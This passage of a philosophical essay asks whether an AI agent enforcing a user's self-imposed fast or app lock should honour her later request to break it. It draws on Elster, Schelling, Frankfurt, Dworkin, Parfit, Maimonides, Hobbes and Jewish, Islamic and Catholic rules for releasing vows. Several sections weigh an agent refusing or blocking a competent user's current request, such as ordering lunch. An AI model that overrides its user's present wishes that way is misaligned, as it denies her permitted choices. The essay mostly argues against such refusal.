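The user unlocks her apps by praying, which is also unusual because prayer has religious value in itself, at least if she means it. A person who prays and then spends an hour on Instagram has fully kept the rule, since its purpose was to put prayer first. BibleLock's *Put God first* even describes the app time as a reward, which could teach people to hurry through prayers to get to their phones. An agent could not easily offer the same way out of a fast. If the user prayed at 3 p.m. and then ate the sandwich, she would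 still have broken her fast, so a prayer before lunch could only give her time to reconsider.

### When someone else makes the rule

In the most troubling reported cases, the person who oversaw the software had also imposed the rule. Wired's 2022 investigation, as summarised in ChurchLeaders' *Porn Accountability Platform Covenant Eyes Responds To Accusations of Violating Privacy*, reported that Grant Hao-Wei Lin's church, Gracepoint, required him to install Covenant Eyes after he came out to one of its leaders. Within a month, the leader was sending him accusatory emails about websites that were not pornographic. Another person, who had installed Accountable2You to help her avoid pornography, said her pastor confronted her because she had read a Wikipedia article about atheism.

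Gracepoint replied that it expects only volunteer staff to use accountability software, that they choose who sees their activity, and that it now discourages them from choosing their leaders. All five former members whom Wired interviewed said a church leader had seen theirs. Covenant Eyes said it forbids monitoring without consent and that shame tends to grow when the person monitoring is an authority figure. Google removed both apps from its store because of how they used Android's accessibility features, but both companies disputed the decision. The Equal Justice Initiative says courts in at least five American states have used Covenant Eyes on people awaiting trial or on parole.

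Consent within families is harder to judge from outside. Bos reports in *New US House Speaker Installs Anti-Porn Software On Son's Devices* that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said he and his 17-year-old son had both signed up to Covenant Eyes voluntarily. That may well be true, but a father is poorly placed to vouch for his son's consent. Microsoft's secular family software addresses this problem by letting children aged 13 or over turn off activity reports, which a parent can then restart only with the child's consent.

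Defenders of these arrangements argue that people can freely choose to live under shared rules. The news site Kikar HaShabbat (2026) reported that after Amit's remark about two phones, the haredi party Shas accused him of mocking a huge public that chooses to raise its children in a protected and pure environment. Shas added that every community has a right to live by its faith. Jacob Lupfer, a columnist for Religion News Service, doubts that the apps work but thinks that people who accept monitoring follow "an honorable, humane intuition to let themselves be known". They have presumably tried to resist alone and failed.

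Most communities are hard to leave, and a haredi mother may want the rule to bind her neighbours too, because it is much easier to refuse a child a smartphone if none of his classmates has one. The phones' recognisable numbers help keep such a rule shared. An adult who understands all this and signs up has bound herself, even though she did not write the rule.

But the reply works better for the parents than for the children, who did not choose the environment. It also concerns the decision to join, and someone who joined freely at 20 may want to leave at 35. A legal right to leave a religion would not get her children back into their school. The 2024 law is also harder for the defenders to justify, since a community that people stay in by choice should not need parliament to take away the phone numbers of those who leave.

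### What an agent could check

An agent asked to relax a rule should try to find out whether the user really chose it. It can first check who created the rule. If it came from an administrator's account, or a parent or employer set it before the user first logged in, the user has not made a Ulysses contract. But a log may not show pressure from other people. Lin may well have installed Covenant Eyes himself, in which case the log would have recorded him as a voluntary user. When a user sets a rule, the agent could ask whether anyone else wanted her to set it.

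The agent could also check who pays for the account, since a congregation that pays can usually cancel the service or appoint the administrator. Payment alone is weak evidence, because many couples share a bill without controlling each other. But if a church pays and its pastor also receives the reports, the agent has reason to doubt that the user is free to object.

The agent's most useful check is probably whether she can remove the key holder on an ordinary day, such as a Tuesday. The agent would learn little by checking during the fast or on Saturday, because a hard lock that she chose for herself would also stop her then. If she can replace her rabbi or her husband with a friend on a Tuesday, without his approval, his power on Saturday plausibly comes from her. If he can veto his own removal on any day, as Canopy's human partners can, she may have stopped consenting long ago without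 anything in the account to show it.

The agent could not tell from account settings whether her marriage or her child's place at school was under threat. It would have to ask her, in a conversation that the key holder cannot read.

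## Arguments over which instruction has authority

A user can freely choose a rule on Thursday and just as freely ask to break it on Friday. Pelc (2026) writes in *Ulysses Unbound* that he often discusses with his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Both are their captain, and the one tied to the mast has spoken more recently. Assistants normally follow the newer of two orders, because people change their minds and expect their latest instruction to be followed. Anyone who thinks the earlier instruction should take priority has to explain why this case is different.

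### Elster, Schelling and Frankfurt on divided selves

The political theorist Jon Elster helped to make Ulysses the standard example of self-binding. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2009) says that the title essay of his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens* tried to characterise the idea and illustrate it from human and animal behaviour. On his definition, as Verbeek (2007) reports it, a person commits herself when she acts now so that she will later have fewer options than she would otherwise have had. Thursday's instruction was therefore a commitment only if the agent refuses to order lunch when she asks, because otherwise she has lost no option.

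Elster also thinks that Ulysses needs the ropes. In his view, to prefer something is to choose it when offered the choice, so nobody can choose against her own preference by resolve alone. Religious people may find this odd, since much of fasting is wanting food and not eating it. The view explains why Ulysses should ask to be tied up if he wants to get home, but it doesn't give the crew a reason to leave him tied up when he begs for release. If preferring is choosing, the user preferred the fast on Thursday and prefers lunch on Friday, and neither preference is more hers than the other.

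In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling asks what helpers should do. He begins with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. The whale has severed Ahab's leg, and three seamen hold him down while the blacksmith brings a red-hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab understands what is about to happen and begs them in clear language to stop. They burn him anyway, and he later bears them no grudge. Schelling thinks nobody doubts that they did what they had to do.

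Ahab's case shows that a sane and well-informed plea can sometimes be overruled. But the sailors were probably saving his life, and the harm from breaking one fast is hard to compare with death unless one shares the user's religion. The user also gave an instruction in advance, whereas Ahab had not asked the sailors beforehand to ignore him.

Schelling separates this kind of conflict from ordinary changes of mood. A traveller who expects to want a film this evening books a hotel room with a television. Another expects to want the film but wishes he wouldn't, so he asks for a room without a television. The user who forbids Friday's lunch is like the second traveller, except that she has asked someone else to help. Schelling asks whether we must keep a promise to frustrate a person if he later releases us from it, and whether we may.

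He gives no general rule. He finds that in familiar cases people side with the earlier self, because they will have to explain themselves to him tomorrow when he is sober. He finds appetite, including appetite for food, harder to judge. Some attempts to give up cigarettes are so hopeless that giving in is better than constant failure. His list of moods that temporarily overwhelm a person includes anger, revenge and "religious fervor". A user who comes home from a moving service and tells her agent to hold her to a three-day fast may be less clear-headed then than on the second afternoon of the fast.

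Schelling also doubts that people who think about these cases are impartial. He believes that the self who sets an alarm clock fully appreciates how unpleasant it is to get up, but he adds, "I am not in bed." Likewise, most people who write about fasting are presumably not fasting at the time.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to say which desire is a person's own. In a 1971 paper, he distinguished first-order desires, such as a desire for a drug, from second-order volitions, which are desires about which first-order desire to act on. In a passage quoted in Pomona College course notes, he writes that an unwilling addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. If the user wants a sandwich but also wants her wish to fast to prevail, she resembles this addict, and Thursday's instruction expresses her will better than Friday's request.

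The ranking can also favor the later request. A woman who has left her religion may still dread eating on a fast day and wish that the dread did not stop her. Her request for lunch then expresses the second-order volition. An agent that refused would be acting on a feeling she is trying to get rid of.

Frankfurt also didn't address when other people may restrain someone. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that he separated freedom of the will from freedom of action, which is roughly the absence of physical restraint or coercion. An agent that blocks lunch limits the user's freedom of action but doesn't change her desires. She still wants to eat and can't, whereas Frankfurt's free person makes her own will match the desires she wants to act on.

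### Present bias in numbers

Economists often explain reversals like the user's by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. Suppose keeping the fast is worth 10 to her, but the benefit comes after nightfall. Eating lunch is worth 7, and the benefit is immediate. She multiplies the value of any delayed benefit by 0.6.

On Thursday, the fast and lunch are both in the future. The fast counts for 10 × 0.6 = 6 and lunch for 7 × 0.6 = 4.2, so she chooses the fast and instructs her agent. At 3 p.m. on Friday, lunch is immediate and counts for the full 7, while the fast still counts for 6, so she asks for lunch. The fast is still worth 10 to her, and that evening she will wish she had kept it.

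Now suppose she has stopped believing and the fast is worth only 2 to her, perhaps because her family still fasts together.

| Value of the fast | The day before | At 3 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fast 6, lunch 4.2: she chooses the fast | Fast 6, lunch 7: she eats |
| 2 | Fast 1.2, lunch 4.2: she chooses lunch | Fast 1.2, lunch 7: she eats |

After her belief changes, she prefers eating no matter how far ahead she chooses. With lunch at 7, she reverses her preference only if the fast is worth between 7 and 7 ÷ 0.6, or about 11.7. If it is worth more, she keeps the fast without help, and if it is worth less, she would not choose it even a week ahead. Her belief can also weaken without making the fast worth less than lunch. If the fast fell in value from 10 to 8, she would still plan to keep it and still give in at three o'clock.

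The agent gets the same message at 3 p.m. in both cases, but the two women differ in how much they want lunch. The believer prefers it by only 1 point, so any immediate nuisance worse than that, such as a walk to the shop, would make her prefer fasting again. The woman who no longer believes prefers it by 5.8 points and would put up with the walk. On these numbers, a soft lock could stop the believer's lapse without trapping the woman whose beliefs had changed. Real preferences can't be measured this exactly, and a hungrier believer might value lunch at 9, in which case the nuisance would have to exceed 3 points.

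The model does not prove that Thursday's ranking is right unless the 0.6 is a mistake on her part. Someone could argue instead that people underestimate hunger when they are full, and that she only knows what she is giving up at 3 p.m. This argument is more convincing for a first fast than for a twentieth.

### Dworkin and his critics

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote the best-known defence of earlier decisions. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he asks why others should respect choices that are bad for the person making them. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. Dworkin rejects this as the main reason, because people are also entitled to do things they admit are bad for them, such as smoking. He defends what he calls the integrity view, that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives around their own character and convictions.

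On that view, people have good reason to want control over what happens to them after they lose their faculties. Dworkin therefore argues for precedent autonomy, the authority of a competent person's past decisions over her treatment once she is no longer competent. His most famous example is Margo, a woman with severe dementia who recognises nobody but seems full of childish delight (summarised in Cowley, 2018, *Dementia, identity and the role of friends*). Before her illness, she signed a document refusing life-saving treatment. She now has pneumonia, which is easy to treat. Dworkin would follow the refusal and let her die.

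Dworkin considered a case much closer to the user's, and his answer suggests that the agent should not refuse lunch. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one out of weakness. The man wants to be tied, like Ulysses, "to the mast of his faith". After an accident, he needs blood and pleads for it. If the accident has deranged him, Dworkin would withhold the blood, because a deranged plea cannot cancel a competent decision. If he is competent and finds that he wants to live, Dworkin would give him the blood, even if everyone is confident that he will be appalled tomorrow.

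Correctly predicting that someone will regret a competent request is therefore not enough to justify overriding it. Dworkin adds that at least some weak-willed acts, in which people abandon settled convictions under great temptation, are still autonomous. Ordinary hunger leaves the user competent, so on Dworkin's account her request has authority whether it is a lapse or a change of belief.

In one respect, the case for following the earlier instruction is stronger for the user than for the Witness. He cannot give himself a transfusion, so a doctor who refused would decide the matter for him. If the user's agent merely declines to place the order, she can still walk to a shop and choose what she eats, so Dworkin's argument has less force. It applies much more strongly to an agent that cancels meals she orders herself.

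Dworkin's critics want to give even incompetent patients more say. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied that carers should attend to the interests Margo has now, since she still enjoys her life and no longer cares about her former principles. Dresser added that people sign directives with little idea of what their later condition will be like. University of Virginia School of Law's *Dresser* reports a lecture in which she accepted that people need to plan ahead but argued that complete autonomy was not the solution for dementia patients.

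Another critic, Jaworska, argues in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* that some dementia patients can still value things, and so still have the kind of interests Dworkin thought they had lost. *Advance decisions in dementia* defends some right for patients to make choices in the present, because it gives them a sense of liberty.

None of these writers was discussing a healthy adult who is hungry. Still, if Margo's present wishes deserve weight, the user's deserve more, because she can explain them and compare them with what she wanted on Thursday. She will also be the one who goes hungry if the instruction is followed, whereas she had eaten lunch the day she gave it.

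### Parfit's nineteenth-century Russian

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, defended the earlier instruction more radically, by questioning whether the two instructions come from the same person. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he compares a person to a nation. England survived the Norman Conquest in some respects and not in others, and once we know what continued and what changed, there is no further fact to discover. On what he calls the Complex View, people last through time in the same way. Memories, intentions and character traits connect the parts of a life, and these connections can be strong or weak. When they become weak enough, we might speak of a "later self".

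Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give away the land automatically and that only his wife's consent can revoke. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." In middle age he asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. She may feel that he can't release her, because she made the promise to the young man she married, who no longer exists.

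Parfit contrasts the Russian's case with that of a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The smoker can't release the friend by begging, but only because addiction clouds his judgement, as extreme pain and extraordinary temptation also can. Parfit writes that most of us believe a person of sound mind can always waive a commitment made to him, whatever it says. Under this rule, the Russian can release his wife from her promise unless she thinks of him as two successive selves.

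This has an odd result for religious constraints. In a lapse, the user at 3 p.m. is plainly the same self as on Thursday, so she can release the agent unless hunger has clouded her judgement, which ordinary hunger probably hasn't. After a change of belief, however, the woman who gave the instruction may, in Parfit's sense, no longer exist, so nobody can cancel it. The agent would then have the strongest reason to enforce the fast when the user no longer believes in it.

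That is a reason to doubt that the example applies here. If the later woman is someone else, the earlier one had no right to impose a fast on her. The Russian's arrangement to give away land would at least benefit peasants, whereas nobody else benefits when the user goes without lunch. *Later selves and moral principles* itself contains a similar argument. Parfit finds it plausible that a person who says "I, and all my later selves, shall help you" binds only the present self. The user's promise to fast would then weaken along with her connection to the woman who made it.

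Parfit also claims that the Complex View makes such conclusions more plausible, not that it entails them. He returned to the example in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Philosophers continued to discuss what it implies about promising, for instance in *Parfit and the Russians*.

### Maimonides on the real will

In his laws of divorce, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher and legal authority Maimonides gives an explanation that would apply to both a lapse and a change of belief (*Gerushin Chapter 2*, translated by Chabad.org). A Jewish divorce requires the husband to give his wife a document, the *get*, of his own free will. When the law obliges a husband to divorce and he refuses, Maimonides rules that the court should have him beaten until he says "I want to", and that the divorce is then valid.

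He addresses the objection that a man who agrees under a beating does not agree freely. He answers that compulsion means forcing someone to do what the Torah does not require, such as selling a field. The reluctant husband wants to belong to the Jewish people, so he wants to keep all the commandments, and only his evil inclination stands in the way. The beating weakens that inclination, and his consent then expresses what he wanted all along.

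Some readers extend the idea to every Jew. Derher (2021), a magazine of the Chabad Hasidic movement, quotes the passage and compares the soul to a flame that always rises towards its source. On this reading, a user who asks for lunch on a fast day still wants to fast, and so does a user who says she no longer believes. Nothing she said would count as evidence against her hidden will, so an agent built on this principle would never have to release anyone from a commandment.

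Maimonides' ruling is much narrower. It concerns a court enforcing a duty that already exists in law, and the husband must still say that he consents. If his hidden will were enough, the court could issue the *get* (bill of divorce) without hearing from him. When a Jewish court mistakenly coerces a man whom the law does not require to divorce, the *get* is unacceptable under rabbinic law. If non-Jews force such a man on their own initiative, it is void. A fast that the user invented for herself would not be a commandment, so wanting to be a good Jew would not imply that she wants to keep it. A vow would come closer, since the Torah requires people to keep their vows.

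The passage also explains why a coerced divorce is valid, and does not give general permission to coerce. *Unilateral Divorce against the Husband's Will*, from the Institute for Jewish Ideas and Ideals, presents it alongside another explanation, based on a rule against refusing something when one gains nothing by refusing. That rule makes sense in a divorce because the husband's refusal makes his wife suffer, but no one else suffers if the user eats lunch.

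Finally, Maimonides assumes that the husband wants to remain part of his people. That is a reasonable assumption about someone who is hungry and will be back in synagogue tomorrow, but it is the point in dispute for someone who has left the religion. His argument can support the view that a lapse does not express the user's deepest wishes, but it does not give an agent authority to enforce a fast or a way to discover that the user's beliefs have changed.

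### Whether a person can bind herself

The classic argument for the later request comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that a ruler is not subject to his own civil laws, since he can repeal any that trouble him. His general principle is that a person who can bind can also release, so someone who is bound only to himself is not bound.

Modern philosophers, including Marcus Singer, Connie Rosati and Daniel Muñoz, have discussed the same problem as a puzzle about promises to oneself. Normally, the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. If I promise to repay you, you can let me off, but I can't let myself off. When I promise myself to fast, I both make and receive the promise, so I can let myself off whenever I like. It is hard to see how such a promise could bind me.

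One response is to accept the conclusion and treat self-promises as mere resolutions. Another is that a promise can bind until someone gives a release, even if the release is easy to give. A friend can forgive a debt in one sentence, but the debtor owes the money until she does. Similarly, a woman who absent-mindedly eats a biscuit at 3 p.m. has broken her promise to herself, while one who thinks it over and decides to end the fast has released herself. On this view, the agent has a reason to ask which the user is doing, but no reason to keep refusing once she has clearly decided to end the fast.

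Telling someone else about a commitment can change it. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, distinguishes a commitment a person makes to herself from one she makes to others, who may then rely on her to follow through. If the user has promised her sister that they will fast together, the sister has a claim that the user can't simply cancel. An agent ordinarily has no such stake, since it does not plan its own day around her fasting and she does not wrong it by eating.

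In *Part I* of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that bonds such as promises get their strength from fear of what will happen if we break them, not from their own nature, since "nothing is more easily broken then a mans word". A person who knows she might break her word therefore has a reason to use an agent as well as a promise, though the agent only makes the promise harder to break and doesn't create a new obligation.

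### A duty to God and an agent's mandate

Hobbes's argument applies to someone bound only to himself. A believer who fasts is bound to God, or thinks she is, and she cannot release herself from an obligation to someone else. Hobbes allows for this in Part II of *Leviathan*, where the ruler who can do no injustice to his subjects is still "the Subject of God" and must observe the laws of nature. Many religions have procedures for annulling vows, but a person usually can't end her vow just by changing her mind.

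She can withdraw the agent's mandate, the authority she gave it to act for her, even though she still owes God the fast. God gave the agent no instructions, and she did not need God's permission to install it. Her duty to fast is therefore not a reason for the agent to ignore her request. Similarly, a man who asks his brother to hold his wallet until he has paid the rent can ask for it back early, although he still owes his landlord the rent.

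Under this answer, the agent needs to know only whether the person who authorised it has withdrawn that authority. It also avoids having to decide whether God commanded the fast, or whether the user is right to stop believing so, which it is badly placed to judge. The approach works equally well if the user is a devout woman having a bad afternoon, an atheist who fasts with her husband, or someone in between.

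On Thursday the user might vow to God not only to fast but also to leave the agent's restriction in place until nightfall. Turning it off would then break the vow, but a person can have the power to do what she has promised not to do. A husband who vows never to sell the family house can still sell it if he is the sole owner. The user's vow gives her a religious reason not to withdraw the mandate, and perhaps gives the agent a reason to remind her of what she said, but it does not transfer the mandate to God or to the agent.

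The same chapter of Maimonides' laws treats human agents strictly. If a husband tells two men to write a *get* and hand it to a messenger, and the *get* turns out to be void, they may not write another without consulting him, because they may already have done all he asked. If a healthy man orders a *get* and then becomes mentally disturbed, his agents must wait until he recovers. His authority over them is only suspended in the meantime, so once he recovers they may carry on without asking him again.

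A Ulysses contract works in the opposite way, because the enforcer acts when the person's judgement fails. The divorce rule concerns an irreversible act that agents perform for someone, so it doesn't show that agents may never restrain that person. But it suggests that a legal tradition can have a strong idea of a person's real will without letting agents guess how far their instructions extend.

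Suppose that Thursday's instruction had explicitly covered a later request: "Don't order lunch, even if I tell you I've changed my mind." This is the best case for the earlier instruction, because the agent knows that on Thursday she expected to ask and wanted it to refuse. Even so, she would keep the authority to change the instruction now unless she was able to give that authority away, and Dworkin and Parfit both doubt that such an instruction binds a person of sound mind. But if she foresaw exactly this request, the agent has good reason to remind her of that and make sure she means it before complying.

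### The religious worth of an enforced fast

If the agent does hold her to the rule, a critic could object that she gains nothing religiously. The Islamic saying that the fast belongs to God rests on what the person gives up for his sake. Someone who goes hungry because her agent cancelled every food order may not have given anything up. Even when Maimonides' court forces a husband to grant a divorce, it requires him to say that he is willing.

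The natural reply is that the user chose the constraint, and that choosing it was itself an act of observance. Believers often arrange their surroundings to make a rule easier to keep. A Jewish family that clears the house of bread before Passover, when eating it is forbidden, is no less sincere for having removed the temptation. On Thursday the user took her own weakness seriously, which may show more devotion than relying on luck.

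The reply works well when she has only asked the agent not to help. At 3 p.m. she can still go to the shop, so she still has to decide not to. The agent has made the fast a little easier and left her something to offer. If the agent blocked every route to food, she would have much less to offer, because nothing after Thursday would depend on her. She could perhaps claim credit for deciding to submit to the block, but hardly for six separate hours of self-denial.

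This argument fails altogether after a change of belief. The woman's choice on Thursday may have been sincere, and in a religious view it may keep whatever worth it had. But continuing to enforce it adds nothing to that worth, because she is no longer going hungry for God and is only waiting for the restriction to expire.

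## How religions release people from vows and fasts

A believer who owes God a fast can't cancel it just by changing her mind, but there may be other ways to end the obligation. Jewish, Muslim, Catholic and Buddhist authorities have worked out in detail how a binding commitment ends. Much depends on whether the person took on the duty herself or God commanded it.

### Jewish annulment of vows

Numbers 30 says that a man who makes a vow "shall not profane his word". In Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Nedarim*, Rav Judah, quoting his teacher Samuel, stresses that the man himself can't profane his word, which implies that someone else can, namely a sage. People therefore can't annul their own vows, however good their reasons.

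*Hatarat Nedarim (Annulment of Vows)*, from the Orthodox legal series Peninei Halakha, describes the current practice. The person who made the vow goes before three men, who need not be rabbis but must be able to follow the Torah and understand what annulling a vow means. They may be the person's relatives, though a husband can't serve on his wife's panel, and they can meet at night because an annulment is not a court judgment. The person describes the vow and expresses regret, and the men reply three times with "It is permitted to you" or a similar phrase. The person must give the details because the sages feared that a panel might otherwise annul a vow that was keeping someone from sin. A married woman can ask her husband to seek annulment for her along with his own, but an unmarried woman can't appoint anyone to go for her, which presumably rules out sending an AI agent.

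Talmudic rabbis disagreed about what reason a person needs to be released from a vow. Some accepted regret alone. Others required an "opening", a fact that would have stopped the person from vowing if they had thought of it. Hadran's *Nedarim 21*, a page of Talmud on a study site, records some of their questions. Rav Huna asked a man, "Is your heart upon you?", meaning whether he still wanted what he had wanted when he vowed. The man said no, and Rav Huna released him. Rabba bar Rav Huna asked another man whether he would have vowed if ten people had been there to calm him down. A third man told Rabbi Elazar that he had wanted the vow only because people had made him angry.

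The medieval commentator Nissim of Gerona, known as the Ran, set a stricter test for regret. According to the study notes *Nedarim 3*, he held that the person must regret having made the vow. Disliking only that it still applies isn't enough, because everyone who asks for an annulment dislikes that.

If the user vowed to fast and at 3 p.m. wants a sandwich but is still glad she made the vow, she fails the Ran's test. Hunger can still count, because in Maimonides' formula for oaths the person may say that she would never have sworn if she had known how much she would suffer. Her release depends on whether she now rejects Thursday's decision, and asking the same question may help an agent tell a lapse from a change of belief.

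Because the person regrets the vow from the start, the release also cancels it from the start. Dafyomi.co.il's *Are We Pose'ach with Regret* mentions a rabbi who, according to some, had vowed a series of fasts and would not regret them from the beginning, in case he lost the reward for those he had already kept. The user might hesitate for the same reason after fasting since dawn. Maimonides also lets a person have an oath annulled after breaking it, even once the court has tied him up for a flogging. If the user breaks a vowed fast at three, the vow might therefore still be annulled that evening, but this is not a good reason to eat before seeking release.

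### Limits on the way out

Rabbis also worried about making annulment too easy. Rabbi Eliezer wanted to ask people seeking annulment whether they would have vowed if they had known it would shame their parents. In the passage on Sefaria, the other sages refuse, and Rabbi Tzadok objects that one might as well ask about the honour of God, in which case "there are no vows". Abaye explains that few people would dare to say they would have vowed anyway, so they would claim a regret they did not feel. An agent that asked a devout user "Would God really want you to suffer?" would have the same difficulty.

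The sages also disagreed about whether new circumstances could justify releasing someone from a vow. Suppose a man vows to take no benefit from a neighbour, who then becomes the town scribe. Rabbi Eliezer would accept the appointment as grounds for release, but the majority would not. Maimonides follows the majority, but he allows release if the man comes to regret the vow itself because of the appointment. It isn't enough for him to wish that the neighbour had not got the job.

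Sefaria's *Nedarim* includes comic stories about panels that could not find an opening. In one, the sages moved from sun to shade and back again while a man kept saying he would still have vowed. Finally someone asked whether he would have vowed if he had known how much trouble he would cause them, and he said no. In another, a launderer lost patience and hit the petitioner, Rabbi Yishmael, who then said he would not have vowed if he had known this would happen. The sages clearly wanted to release both men, but they released neither until he gave a valid answer.

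A person can also try to rule out release in advance by swearing an oath and then swearing never to have it annulled. Maimonides says that this person must have the second oath annulled and then the first. If the user had sworn on Thursday not to eat and not to seek release, she would need two annulments on Friday instead of one. The main exception is an oath made dependent on the understanding of many other people, which a sage may annul only for the sake of a commandment. Maimonides also says that nobody can annul an oath before it takes effect. If she had second thoughts on Thursday night about a fast that began at dawn, she would have to wait until morning to have the oath annulled.

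### Cancelling vows before making them

The Talmud (Nedarim 23b) allows a person to stand up on Rosh Hashanah, the Jewish New Year, and declare void any vows they make in the coming year. According to Steinsaltz's *Nedarim 23a-b* (2015), the Rosh, a medieval authority, thought any other day would do as well. Many people trace Kol Nidre, the declaration that opens Yom Kippur, to this passage. *Shavua Matters 23* explains that medieval rabbis disagreed about whether Kol Nidre annuls past vows or cancels future ones.

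Most authorities hold that this declaration works only if the person has forgotten it by the time she vows, according to *Disclaiming Future Vows*, also from Peninei Halakha. If she remembers it and vows anyway, the new vow overrides it. In practice, even someone who made the declaration goes to three men if she doesn't want to keep a vow, partly because people might stop taking vows seriously if most of them were cancelled automatically. The declaration has no effect on a vow she makes to another person, and the usual text excludes a fast that she accepts the afternoon before.

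The declaration is more useful for good habits. In Jewish law, doing something pious three times can turn it into a vow unless the person says *bli neder*, "without a vow". All Daf's *468. The Absolution of Vows* advises people who adopt a strict practice for self-control to say first that it is not a vow. If the user wants the agent's help with discipline but no new obligation to God, she could say *bli neder* when she sets the rule on Thursday, and she would not need the panel to release her on Friday.

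### Moving a fast to another day

According to Hadran's *Taanit 12*, a person has to accept a private Jewish fast the day before. Rabba bar Sheila compared someone who goes without food but hasn't accepted the fast to a bellows full of air. Rav held that a person may "borrow his fast and repay", which means eating today and fasting another day. In one version of the discussion, Shmuel went further and held that, unless the person had made a vow, he had only undertaken to cause himself some discomfort and owed nothing if he couldn't manage it.

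Many commentators let people move a fast only if they had not fixed it to a particular date, but Steinsaltz's *Ta'anit 12a-b* (2014) lists several medieval authorities who allowed it even if they had. A fast over a bad dream can't be moved, because it works only on the day of the dream. Rav Yehoshua was keeping such a fast when his hosts served him a fine calf and suggested that he "borrow and repay" by eating that day and fasting on another, so he declined.

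If the user accepted Friday's fast in this way, she may be able to eat lunch and fast on Monday instead. An agent that ordered the lunch and offered to put Monday's fast in her calendar would be closer to Rav's view than one that refused to order until nightfall.

Annulment doesn't help with Saturday's email, because it applies only to obligations that people create for themselves. No panel can annul Shabbat or the fast of Yom Kippur, which Jews regard as God's commands. A Jew who is dangerously ill must eat on Yom Kippur, but that exemption is part of the law and doesn't require a panel.

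### Voluntary fasts and oaths in Islam

Muslims also distinguish between duties that God imposed and those that people choose. Nobody can release a healthy adult from the fast of Ramadan. Someone who breaks the fast by eating without an excuse has sinned and must fast another day. The Hanafi and Maliki schools of Sunni law also require a heavy expiation, such as fasting for two consecutive months or feeding sixty poor people. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools require that expiation only from people who break the fast by having sex.

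A voluntary fast is much easier to end. Shafi'is and Hanbalis let a person stop at any point without a reason and do not require her to make up the day, although they think it better to finish. They cite a saying of Muhammad that the voluntary faster is in command of himself, and a report that Muhammad began one day fasting, learned there was food in the house and ate it.

Hanafis hold that a person who starts a voluntary fast must complete it, and must make it up if she breaks it. They cite the Quran's instruction not to nullify one's deeds (47:33) and a report that Muhammad told two of his wives to make up a voluntary fast they had broken. Malikis require a make-up day only from someone who broke the fast deliberately and without an excuse.

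A Shafi'i user on a voluntary fast doesn't need anyone's permission to eat lunch. An agent that refused to help her do so would be enforcing a rule that her school doesn't have. A Hanafi user would have to make up the fast on another day, and might welcome a reminder before she ate.

A vow to fast is stricter than a voluntary fast because it makes the fast an obligation. Verse 5:89 of the Quran prescribes an expiation for a broken oath: feeding or clothing ten poor people, freeing a slave, or, for someone who can afford none of these, fasting for three days. Muhammad advised anyone who swears to do something and then sees a better course to take that course and make the expiation. The person does not have to appear before a panel or show regret for the oath. Jurists disagree about when the same expiation can settle a broken vow to fast.

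### Catholic dispensation and temporary vows

In the *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent's *Question 88. Vows*), Aquinas compares a vow to a law that a person makes for herself. Lawmakers have the usual case in mind, so a good law can do harm in an unusual one, and someone has to decide that it doesn't apply there. Similarly, a vow that is good in most cases may be evil, useless or an obstacle to something better in a particular case. A Church authority can then grant a dispensation, which lifts the vow altogether, or commute the vow by replacing it with another obligation.

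Aquinas argues that a prelate, rather than the person who made a vow, should decide whether to release her from it. A vow is a promise to God, and whoever receives a promise can decide whether to accept what is offered. In the Church, a prelate stands in God's place. The person who vowed can rely on his decision if there is a cause that at least raises a doubt, but if he releases her for no apparent reason, she still sins by breaking the vow.

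He also writes that people easily misjudge their own condition, so it is better to let a superior decide whether to keep or drop a vow of fasting. But if a person finds that the fast is without doubt a serious burden and can't reach the superior, he "ought not to keep it". Canopy, by contrast, has no clear fallback for a user whose human partner never answers.

Canon law now makes release from a vow fairly easy to obtain. In the Vatican's text of the code, canon 1196 lets a parish priest dispense from a private vow for a just cause, provided that nobody else loses a right. Canon 1197 lets the person who made the vow replace what she promised with something equal or better, but only someone with the power to dispense can replace it with something lesser. So at 3 p.m. the user could replace her fast with an evening's work at a shelter without asking anyone, though she would be hungry when she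 judged whether the two are equal. A vow can also end without a decision, for instance when its purpose disappears. If she had vowed to fast for the success of her brother's operation and the hospital cancelled it, she might owe nothing. A vow made out of grave and unjust fear is void from the start.

Church law sets the Church's fast days, so a parish priest can dispense an individual from one for a good reason, but a rabbi has no equivalent power over Yom Kippur.

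The Church delays permanent commitment for people who enter religious orders. A novice spends at least a year in the community before taking any vows. She then takes temporary vows, normally for three to six years. When they expire, she can leave without anyone's permission, but leaving earlier requires a grave cause and her superior's approval. She takes perpetual vows only after this period. The same approach would suit a weekly fast. The user could set the rule for four Fridays and let it lapse unless she renewed it, so that she could change her mind without having to ask the agent at lunchtime to break the rule.

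Aquinas thought that no human authority could release someone from perpetual vows in a religious order. He argued that solemn profession consecrates a person, and that no prelate can undo a consecration, just as none can make a consecrated chalice unconsecrated while it remains whole. He concluded that not even the pope could turn a professed monk back into a layman, and wrote that the jurists who disagreed did so "ignorantly". The present code of canon law allows release, as those jurists did. A member in perpetual vows can petition to leave for the gravest causes, and permission to leave normally includes dispensation from the vows. A commitment that a leading theologian considered irrevocable may therefore later prove revocable, which is a reason not to make an AI agent treat a commitment as irrevocable on the strength of a single authority.

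### Confessing weakness and leaving the Buddhist order

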